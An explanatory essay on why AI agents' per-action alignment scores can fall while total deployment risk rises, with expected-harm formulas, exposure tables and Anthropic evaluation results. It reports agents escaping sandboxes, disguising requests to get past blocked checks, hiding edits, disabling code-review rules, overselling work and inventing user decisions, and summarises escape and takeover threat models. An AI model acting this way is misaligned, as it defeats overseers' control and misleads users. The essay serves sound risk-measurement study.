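# Why per-action alignment scores can improve while total deployment risk rises

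## How a model can score better and still pose more risk

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Agents sometimes do things that the people using them would never have approved, and AI developers test each new model to learn how often this happens. Many of the resulting scores are frequencies, such as one bad action in a hundred thousand. The harm a model does in real use also depends on how many actions it takes, what its permissions let it reach and how closely anyone watches it. A new model can therefore behave better per action than its predecessor and still leave the people who deploy it with a larger expected loss.

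In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic described its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a *System Card* (2026). Anthropic rated the model the best-aligned it had released, by a wide margin and on almost every dimension it could measure, but said the model probably also posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any release so far.

Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide has the skill to take them to the most remote parts. The extra scope and skill can more than cancel out the extra caution. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article on the release, instead says that caution and capability tend to cancel each other out, which would leave the clients about as safe as they would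 be with the novice. Anthropic's claim was stronger, and someone judging a deployment has to work out whether the added scope and skill merely offset the added caution or outweigh it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview posed more risk despite its better alignment scores. A more capable model does more harm when it acts on bad intentions or a dangerous misreading of a request, especially if it is exceptionally good at cybersecurity. It often uses methods that would not occur to an ordinary user, so people who check its work casually catch less. And because it is useful with more autonomy and stronger permissions, people have an incentive to grant both and oversee it less closely.

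Risk can rise without the model's behavior getting worse. On every assessment that isolated the model's propensities (what it tends to choose, as opposed to what it is able to do), every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked less risky than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Behaviors related to deception fell by more than half. Reckless or destructive actions in agentic work were uniquely rare, though their consequences tended to be more dramatic. Anthropic concluded that the added risk came from the model's capabilities and the new uses they opened up.

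The improvement had exceptions. When external testers started the model partway through a transcript in which it had already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as prior models to continue. The good scores could also mean that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic estimated from the model's internal activity that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Transformer's article raises the concern that such awareness makes it hard to distinguish real alignment from a performance, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, warned that looking highly aligned is different from being highly aligned. If the model was performing, its score may have improved without any change in its true rate of misaligned actions, which would explain how a better score could accompany more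 risk. Anthropic believed that the improvement was real and that risk rose anyway, which is harder to explain.

### What the terms mean

An *action* is one step an agent takes using a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. A *run* is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one task; developers also call it a trajectory, session or transcript. A *deployment* is all the runs of a model in a specified setting and period, such as a company's internal coding work over a year.

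A *misaligned action* is one that the user or developer would not have approved and that was not an honest mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, similarly excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse from its threat model. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a sandbox (a computer walled off from the wider network) and find a way to message the researcher. The model did both. It also posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do, so the posting is a misaligned action regardless of how one judges the escape.

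Another incident is more of a borderline case. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server, and it did so in a way that also took down all similar evaluations, including other users'. The model had been specifically warned to be careful about this, which makes the action harder to see as an honest mistake. Anthropic classed it as reckless, its shorthand for cases where a model appears to ignore constraints set by common sense or explicit instructions.

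The *per-action rate* is the number of misaligned actions divided by the total number of actions, and a *per-action alignment score* is any score based on this rate. Every harmless file that an agent opens increases the denominator, which lowers the rate.

*Exposure* is the number of chances to do harm, and it has four parts. *Volume* is how many actions the model takes. *Autonomy* is how far an agent proceeds without a person approving or checking its actions. *Access* is the agent's set of permissions and tools, often called affordances or privileges. *Stakes* are the size of the loss if an action in a given task goes wrong. Access and stakes often rise together, but they are separate, because the same permission to delete a database can cause a much larger loss if the database holds a hospital's patient records than if it is a test copy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000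 tools for agents, traces a set of past incidents to tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it cannot act on its own.

Many misaligned actions never take effect. When an automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Another check blocked that attempt. The attempt counts toward the per-action rate, but it was not an *effective incident*, which is a misaligned action with high access that takes effect before anyone or anything stops it.

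Finally, *deployment risk* is the expected harm of a deployment over a period, together with the chance of very large losses. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They point out that a model has no such risk in isolation, because the probabilities depend on where and how the system runs. The same behavior may also harm some groups of users more severely than others. A claim that model B is less risky than model A therefore needs to specify both deployments.

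### From actions to expected harm

The expected harm of a deployment is a product of five factors, which one works out for each class of task and then adds up:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k N_k \times r_k \times a_k \times u_k \times L_k$$

For tasks of class *k*, *N* is the number of actions and *r* is the misaligned-action rate. The factor *a* is the share of misaligned actions that had high access, *u* is the share of those that nothing stopped in time, and *L* is the average loss from each one that got through. *N* × *r* is the expected number of misaligned actions, multiplying by *a* gives the number with high access, and multiplying by *u* gives the number of effective incidents. Because each share is conditional on the factors before it, the product does not assume that the factors are independent. It does treat misaligned actions with low access as harmless, but readers who doubt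 this can add a separate term for them.

The formula sums over classes because overall averages can underestimate risk. If an agent misbehaves mostly on the tasks where a failure does the most harm, multiplying its overall misbehavior rate by the average stakes gives too low a figure.

Banks have long used formulas of this kind to calculate the expected loss on a loan, multiplying the probability of default by the share of the money lost in a default and by the amount outstanding. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same approach to AI, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds each scenario from how often a sequence of events begins, the probability that it continues to the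 end and the harm that follows. The two papers agree on the form of the calculation, but Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative and fitting them to real deployments as the central open problem.

To see whether a new model has raised the risk, divide its expected harm by that of the old one. Within a single class of task this gives

$$\frac{H_B}{H_A} = \frac{r_B}{r_A} \times \frac{N_B\,a_B\,u_B\,L_B}{N_A\,a_A\,u_A\,L_A}$$

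where *H* is expected harm, A is the old model and B the new one. The break-even rule follows at once: risk rises when the other factors together grow by more than the rate falls. If the rate drops to a fifth, the other four factors have to grow more than fivefold in combination before the deployment is worse off. That sounds like a lot, but they multiply. Twice as many actions, with a 50% increase in each of the other three, already makes 6.75.

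With several classes of task, the overall ratio is an average of the ratios for each class, weighted by the class's share of the old model's expected harm. This average excludes work that nobody gave to the old model. That work had no expected harm before, so it has no ratio, and any harm the new model does there adds to the total in full. This harm is easy to overlook because a comparison on shared tasks can't include it. Anthropic gave new uses as one reason for the added risk of Mythos Preview.

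The same decomposition helps explain why risk changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks, where expected harm is the number of attacks times the probability of success times the harm per success. The paper compares each pathway with a baseline to identify whether a rise comes from more attacks, a higher probability of success or more harm per success. In its main model, AI increases the number of attacks and makes them more likely to succeed on some pathways, while harm per success stays fixed.

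Anthropic's reasons fit the identity fairly well. Greater harm per failure raises *L*, and methods that escape casual oversight raise *u*. More autonomy and access raise *a*, and they also raise *u* if people stop watching. Anthropic doesn't list *N*, the number of actions, although *N* may be the easiest factor to understand and count.

### Models A and B

Suppose a company replaces one model with another. Both models are fictional and differ only in rate and volume.

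| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 1 million | 5 million |
| Actions per run | 50 | 200 |
| Actions per year | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Misaligned-action rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected misaligned actions per year | 500 | 2,000 |

Model B is five times better on a per-action score, but it does five times as many runs and each run is four times as long, so it takes twenty times as many actions. The company should therefore expect four times as many misaligned actions (20 ÷ 5). If the share of misaligned actions with high access, the share that nothing stops and the average loss are the same as for the other model, expected harm also quadruples.

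Under the break-even rule, model B would need a rate of 1 in 2 million to match model A's total at a billion actions a year. At its actual rate, it would match that total at 250 million actions a year. The company could instead keep the same model and volume and improve oversight. If it cut the share of misaligned actions that aren't stopped in time to a quarter of its previous level, expected harm would return to its original level.

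The company was still right to replace model A with model B. At model A's rate, model B's billion actions would have included 10,000 misaligned ones, so the better rate prevents 8,000 a year. Someone choosing a model for next year's work should therefore choose B, but should also expect more harm than last year. A per-action score is a much better guide to which model to choose than to whether total harm will rise.

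### Whether the factors move together

The identity is true by definition and the break-even rule follows from it, but neither gives any reason to expect exposure to grow when the rate falls. If exposure and the rate were unrelated, a better score would be good news, and growth in use would have separate causes. Whether the factors move together is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much the arithmetic matters in practice. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a term from finance, "wrong-way risk", for the situation in which several factors worsen at once.

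In a post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons to expect this risk to rise with capability. First, people will use more capable AIs more, give them more access and check their work less, because doing so is very productive. Second, more capable AIs can more easily sabotage computer security or safety research while still being used as intended. They also have a better chance of escaping control, although taking over the world after an escape would still be hard, even with a reckless developer. Third, more capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive and work against their developers, without anyone detecting this or training it out. He expects this to become more likely as models do more of their reasoning in forms that humans cannot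 read, and as more of their ability comes from training on long tasks.

Heavier use and greater affordances affect *N*, *a* and *u*, and a greater ability to cause trouble affects *u* and *L*. Greenblatt and Anthropic agree on these factors. Egregious misalignment, however, would raise the rate itself, whereas Anthropic measured a falling rate. Anthropic was mostly describing reckless shortcuts in the service of a user's task, and it believed that Mythos Preview had no significant coherent misaligned goals. Greenblatt, by contrast, is worried about a disposition that stays hidden until it matters, and a per-action score could keep improving even as such a disposition emerged.

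Separating the mechanisms helps in estimating a particular model's risk and in predicting which problems will appear first. Greenblatt thinks that egregious misalignment will probably become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk becomes very large, because the capabilities and affordances needed to do great damage will come later. He is less sure of this if models keep reasoning in legible text. His rough guess is that, without specific countermeasures, AIs that triple the pace of AI research and development would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His figure is 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold and 25% for AIs just able to automate it fully. He calls these numbers very uncertain. They also combine all the mechanisms, so they don't show how much of the increase from 0.25% to 5% would come from heavier use and how much from worse intentions.

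In the Mythos Preview case, the best evidence that a better score can directly increase exposure is Anthropic's account of its own conduct. In tests and early internal use, its staff found the model more reliable and better aligned than any earlier model, so they used it widely, often gave it stronger permissions than its predecessors had, and intervened less often. By this account, the model's good behavior was a cause of the added exposure. This is one company's description of its own habits, with no measurements. Mowshowitz predicts that users in general will also give a more capable model more responsibility and more important work, and supervise it less.

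People can also choose to limit exposure. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, not its alignment, and urged the partners who received it not to use it where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse. With such measures in place, it judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for previous models. Alignment scores also don't improve with every release. In June 2026, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of its behavior and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8. By September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

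## Checking what an alignment score counts

The break-even rule requires a rate of misaligned actions, which developers seldom publish. The alignment scores they publish instead may be the share of test scenarios in which a model crossed a boundary, the share of sessions that contained a serious lie, or an average grade from another AI model. Before using a score, a reader needs to know what the testers counted as a failure, what they divided the failures by, where the test cases came from, and whether severe failures count more than minor ones.

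### What counts as a failure

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Siren gives a model a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, without telling it that it may leave, and puts something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the bait is a credential, a file or an imitation internet service.

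杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, distinguishes three ways a model can fail this test: trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorization. Anthropic's newest models, the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unjustifiable use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. Both results are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the same models. O’Rahilly and Kaviani highlight the first in their summary, as "a fifth to a third of cases", while Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, leads with the second.

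A third figure comes from a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox, such as credentials or files, in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The difference between the two Mythos models is far too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about four scenarios, which is too few to show which is better behaved.

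Of these counts, unjustifiable use comes closest to measuring misaligned actions. Reaching outside the sandbox is harder to classify. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the model's instructions and listed six rules about its boundary, all the models became less likely to do so, by 68% to 96%. This suggests much of the reaching came from unclear rules rather than a willingness to break them.

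An alignment score also counts only the failures that evaluators find. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model took a disallowed action and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In some of these cases, it edited files and kept the changes out of the version history. The most severe incidents happened before the final model's most effective training. The low rate is reassuring, but it excludes any cover-ups that succeeded, which readers would most want to know about.

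Automated behavioral audits produce an average grade rather than a count of failures. One AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior, a second grades the transcripts, and the developer averages the grades. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it presented the result as a single "overall level" of misaligned behavior, which combined the model's own deception with its cooperation when a user tried to misuse it. Anthropic's risk assessment leaves out intentional misuse, but the audit score includes it, so the score could improve because the model refused more bad requests, with no change in what it does on its own initiative.

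### What the failures are divided by

The smallest denominator in use is the action or the completion. A completion is one response from the model and often contains one action. A turn is everything the model does between two messages from the user, and some developers report rates per 100,000 turns from simulated deployments. A scenario is one test case. A run can contain hundreds of actions. Scores that require a model to succeed several times in a row use a block of runs as the unit.

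In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Suppose that each run contained 500 actions and that each of those nine runs contained one unsanctioned action. The per-action rate would be 9 in 21,500, or about 0.04%. That rate alone would not show that the model had taken an unsanctioned action in about one run out of five.

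Which transcripts are included can matter even more than which unit is counted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

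Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, so the apparent rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 while the number of known incidents rises. Anthropic published the counts to show how widely it had searched, and did not offer either as a rate. The smaller pool would give a more informative rate, once it included the transcripts that the first search missed, because the model had a real opportunity to break in in those cases. Adding hundreds of millions of transcripts without that opportunity makes the denominator larger but provides almost no evidence about what the model would do if it had one.

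### Where the cases come from

Siren included pressures meant to tempt the model, such as deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure. Removing them changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. Some scenarios also gave the model wide powers over the computer it was working on, or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything it had looked at. Removing that text had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models that Anthropic tested. A score from a test like this describes a model together with a set of instructions, so a company whose own instructions give agents broad authority should expect something closer to the higher figures. Anthropic warns against reading the results as probabilities of escape in real use.

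One team of researchers looked for two behaviors in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from the team's own internal use. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. The team found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

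In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule requiring review before new code entered a project's main version, merged its own changes and switched the rule back on. In another, an agent questioned its user through a tool that returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up choices, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the record for other agents to follow.

The researchers used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Another Claude model drafted the two detailed rubrics from their descriptions, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked the cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labeled themselves. Whenever the judge called a case severe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest argument that the behavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the ruling. It could remove severe cases but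 not add any, and the rubrics required the judge to treat unknowns as not severe. The researchers also found lies of omission harder to catch than active misbehavior. The true share of severe cases may therefore be higher than the published figures.

Other features of the sample make it hard to apply the 1.9% to another company. Many coding sessions count in the denominator even though they involve no review or monitoring to evade. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. A stricter workplace could show a higher rate simply because it has more checks to evade. The researchers also describe the 1.9% inconsistently, in one place as a share of the SWE-chat sessions and in another as a share of the whole collection.

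### Whether severity counts

The study of coding sessions accounts for severity with a threshold. It counted a case as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing signs of malicious intent) or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a live product. The invented decisions qualified only as flagrant, because they went into a side branch of the project and the agent's work was easy to undo once the user objected. So the 1.9% and 1.8% figures combine flagrant behavior that did little damage with behavior that did a lot. An estimate of expected harm should count these separately, because flagrant behavior is evidence about how the model may behave elsewhere, while consequences bear directly on the loss *L*.

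The sandbox tests have no comparable weighting for damage. Using a forgotten password to read a harmless file can count the same as using it to take over a server. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can also take more serious actions once outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The two models scored almost the same on the escape test, but Mythos 5.2 could well do more damage if it escaped.

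A judge can address this problem by giving worse acts worse grades, but averaging the grades discards much of that information. Suppose a judge grades 100 transcripts from each of two models on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (terrible). The first model gets a 2 on 90 transcripts and a 1 on the other ten. The second gets a 1 on 90 transcripts and a 10 on the other ten. Both average 1.9, although the first is often mildly rude, say, while the second behaves terribly in a tenth of its transcripts.

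Reporting the share of transcripts above a cutoff avoids that mistake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a scale Anthropic used to grade whether a model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. Grades from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence or no connection to the model's behavior, and Anthropic reported the share of transcripts graded 6 or higher. A cutoff also loses information, because a 6 and a 10 count the same. A small chart of the full distribution of grades would let readers see the worst cases.

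### Why one score cannot be converted into another

The scores differ in so many respects at once that arranging them from best to worst would be meaningless.

| Score | What counts | Divided by | Source of cases | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, escape test: 3.1% | Use of material outside the sandbox | Scenarios | Weakened sandboxes | Not weighted |
| Newest Claude models, Siren: 0.6–1.6% | Unjustifiable use of outside material | Scenarios | Weakened sandboxes with bait | Not weighted |
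| Mythos Preview, cover-ups: under 0.001% | Disallowed acts that the model tried to hide | Interactions | Interactions with the model | One serious type of act |
| Mythos 5, UK hacking test: 9 of 43 | At least one unsanctioned action with real effects | Runs | A hacking challenge with internet access | Not weighted |
| Behavioral audit of Mythos 5 | Grades for many kinds of behavior | Transcripts | Conversations with a simulated user | Partly, through the grades |
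| Coding agents: 1.9% and 1.8% | Severe monitor evasion; severe overselling | Sessions | Real coding work | Threshold |

Even changing the denominator alone takes more information than the score contains. Let *p* be the share of runs with at least one misaligned action, *m* the average number of misaligned actions in those runs, and *n* the average number of actions in all runs. The per-action rate is then

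$$r = \frac{p \times m}{n}$$

The 1.9% of coding sessions with severe monitor evasion can correspond to very different rates per action. If sessions average 500 actions and each bad one contains a single act of evasion, the rate is about 4 per 100,000 actions. If they average 20 actions and each bad one contains three acts, the rate is 285 per 100,000, about 75 times as high. Without access to the logs to count *m* and *n* directly, a reader would be guessing at the per-action rate.

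Converting a rate from tempting scenarios to ordinary work is harder still, because one would also need to know how often comparable temptations arise in ordinary work. No formula converts the rate of one kind of failure into the rate of another. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found unwanted behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That upper limit is ten times the one for cover-ups by Mythos Preview, but this doesn't mean Mythos 5.1 behaved ten times worse, because its figure covers a broader set of misbehavior and is a share of completions rather than interactions.

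The choice of denominator also changes how models A and B compare. Model B's rate of misaligned actions is 80% lower than A's per action but only 20% lower per run, because B takes 200 actions per run and A takes 50. In 10,000 runs, A should produce 5 misaligned actions and B should produce 4.

### How smaller steps dilute a rate

Suppose an agent causes 100 incidents in 10 million actions, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Its developers then change its tools so that the same work takes five times as many steps, for example by having it open files one by one instead of reading a whole folder at once. The agent now takes 50 million actions and still causes 100 incidents, so its rate falls to 1 in 500,000. Its score is five times better, even though its users are harmed as much as before.

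Those are also the rates of models A and B, and how much of B's advantage is real depends on why its runs are four times as long. If people give B tasks four times as big, its better rate reflects better behavior. If it does the same tasks as A in smaller steps, most of the improvement is dilution from the extra actions. In that case, A would have needed only 250 million actions to do B's 5 million runs, and would have committed 2,500 misaligned ones, compared with B's 2,000. B would still be the better choice, but it would prevent 500 misaligned actions a year, not the 8,000 calculated by applying A's rate to B's billion actions.

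Extra harmless actions can dilute the per-action rate of misbehavior even when nobody is trying to improve the score. An agent that rereads a file before every edit and reruns the tests afterward takes more harmless actions, and may well be more careful. Logging fewer actions can have the opposite effect. An agent that writes one script to change a thousand files may log one action where an older agent logged a thousand, so its per-action rate will look worse for the same amount of harm. Counting by transcript doesn't always help, because an agent that hands parts of a job to subagents may produce ten transcripts where it used to produce one.

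The remedy is to count incidents per completed task as well as per action, using tasks of the same kind and size for both models. If the per-action rate falls but the per-task rate stays the same, the agent is just taking more, smaller steps to complete each task.

### How a change in the mix of work distorts a rate

A pooled rate can also rise when a model behaves better on every type of action. Suppose a company sorts its agents' work into low-stakes and high-stakes actions, then upgrades to a model that is twice as good at both. Because the new model is better, the company gives it more of the high-stakes work.

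| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions per million, low stakes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misaligned actions per million, high stakes | 100 | 50 |
| High-stakes share of all actions | 1% | 10% |
| Misaligned actions per million, pooled | 1.99 | 5.45 |

The pooled rates are averages of the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the actions:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99$$

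$$0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 50 = 5.45$$

The failure rate halved in each class, but the overall rate nearly tripled because a much larger share of actions now falls in the class where the model fails most often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pooled rate can also fall when a model gets worse, which is more worrying for anyone relying on a falling score. If a new model were 50% worse in both classes, but high-stakes work fell from 1% of actions to 0.1%, the pooled rate would drop from 1.99 to about 1.65 per million. A developer could get that result by adding a popular free product that people use mostly for trivial requests.

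A fair comparison of the models holds the mix of work fixed. On the old mix, the new model would have a rate of 0.995 per million actions, against the old model's 1.99. On the new mix, the old model would have a rate of 10.9, against the new model's 5.45. The new model's rate is half the old model's on either mix, so the company chose well. But the rate the company experiences will still rise from 1.99 to 5.45, and that increase understates the change, because high-stakes failures have gone from 1 to 5 per million actions. They have grown from about half of all misaligned actions to more than nine in ten.

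The 8,600 coding sessions had this problem. Each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the researchers warned that comparisons between models were unreliable. A model could look bad because people trusted it with the projects with the most rules. The researchers suggested replaying the same tasks with each agent to keep the mix of tasks fixed.

### What the scores are good for

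Siren holds the mix of scenarios fixed by giving every model the same ones. Mythos 5 made unjustifiable use of outside material in 25.8% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 in at most 1.6%. However much the test differs from ordinary work, this is strong evidence that Anthropic's later models are much less prone to this kind of misbehavior under these conditions. Fixed scenarios are equally useful for testing safeguards. Mythos 5's rate fell from 25.8% to 0.1% when it had clear rules in its instructions, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and an automatic check on its commands. The other five models' rates fell to zero with the same safeguards.

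Developers can also use the scores to guide training. If a model fails a quarter of a test's scenarios, they have something to fix, and they can rerun the test after the next round of training to see whether the fix worked. Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement on Siren. According to 杨, its researchers think that training examples and training environments about respecting boundaries may have helped, along with factors they have not identified. If the training environments closely resembled the test, the improvement may be smaller in situations unlike it. A second test built by other people would be a good way to check.

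Repeated testing also catches decline, such as the slight overall drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Anthropic's results for particular behaviors were mixed. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. Mythos 5.1 then halved the rate of unjustifiable use on Siren but became less honest under pressure, more often agreeing to lie when instructed to.

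## Measuring exposure, and whether better scores increase it

The break-even rule compares the fall in the rate of misaligned actions with the growth in exposure. Developers publish some measure of that rate with each new model. Exposure depends on how people use the model, so it has to be measured from records of real use. A table with the same rows for the old and new models is a practical way to organize the figures.

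### Building an exposure table

Measuring exposure starts with counting the actions, usually tool calls, in a fixed period. The next step is to sort them by autonomy (whether a person approved the action, an automatic check did, or neither), access (what the agent's permissions could have reached at that moment, even if it touched less) and stakes. Whether anyone can undo an action is part of its stakes, but it is worth recording separately, because noticing a mistake an hour later helps only if someone can still reverse it.

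Suppose the company that replaced model A with model B sorts a year of actions under each.

| Kind of action | Access | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Model A | Model B | No person approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary files | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | 30 million | 600 million | 95% |
| Editing files in the agent's own workspace | Low | Low | Yes | 17.5 million | 350 million | 80% |
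| Changing shared or live systems | High | High | With effort | 2.1 million | 42 million | 50% |
| Sending emails, making payments, deleting data that has no backup | High | High | No | 0.4 million | 8 million | 20% |
| Total | | | | 50 million | 1 billion | 87% |

A real table would need more rows, because access and stakes don't always rise together. In this example, the two models do the same mix of work, so every row is twenty times larger under model B. Agents took 80,000 irreversible actions a year without a person's approval under model A, and they take 1.6 million under model B.

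The company should sort actions by all these properties at once. Separate totals would show that 87% of model B's actions had no approval and that 0.8% were irreversible, but the number of actions that were both unapproved and irreversible could be anywhere from zero to 8 million.

The two high-access rows contain 5% of all actions. The factor *a* in the formula for expected harm is instead the share of *misaligned* actions that had high access. If an agent misbehaves more often when it has wider permissions, *a* will be higher than 5%.

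### Where the figures come from

The company that runs the agents can find most of these figures in its own logs. The company that provides the model sees less.

| Figure | Where the deploying company can find it | What the model provider may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Tool-call logs | Calls made through other providers' models |
| Actions per run | Session logs of the agent software | Which requests belong to the same run |
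| Autonomy | Permission settings, approvals and interruptions | Human review later in the customer's process |
| Access | Account permissions, credentials and tool lists | Permissions that don't appear in the request |
| Stakes and reversibility | Backups, asset registers and records of the systems that agents changed | Whether an action was real or part of a test, and what it cost |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a provider can measure. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into runs, so it judged each call by its immediate context. It also studied Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, though mostly in software engineering.

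In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The share of calls with no human involvement was therefore more than twice as high on complex tasks (33% versus 13%), and a mistake on some of those tasks could do much more damage.

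These figures probably overstate human oversight. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying data, and they couldn't see any review that customers did afterward, which would make the true figure higher.

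Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. This weighting is right for an exposure table, because the formula for expected harm multiplies the rate by the number of actions. Anthropic lists it as a limitation, which it is when counting customers or uses.

### What the averages hide

Anthropic warned that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier" of risk and autonomy. Only 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude also scored calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed the trades. The group with the highest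 listed risk score consisted of actions that planted disguised backdoors to steal access keys. It scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests.

The scores are useful for comparing groups but have no absolute meaning. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a single bank running an unusual and dangerous agent would not have appeared.

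In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

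Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Approval settings measure it more directly. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had risen to over 40%. Anthropic compared these figures with outside estimates, such as METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, and concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. If so, exposure can keep growing for some time without a new model.

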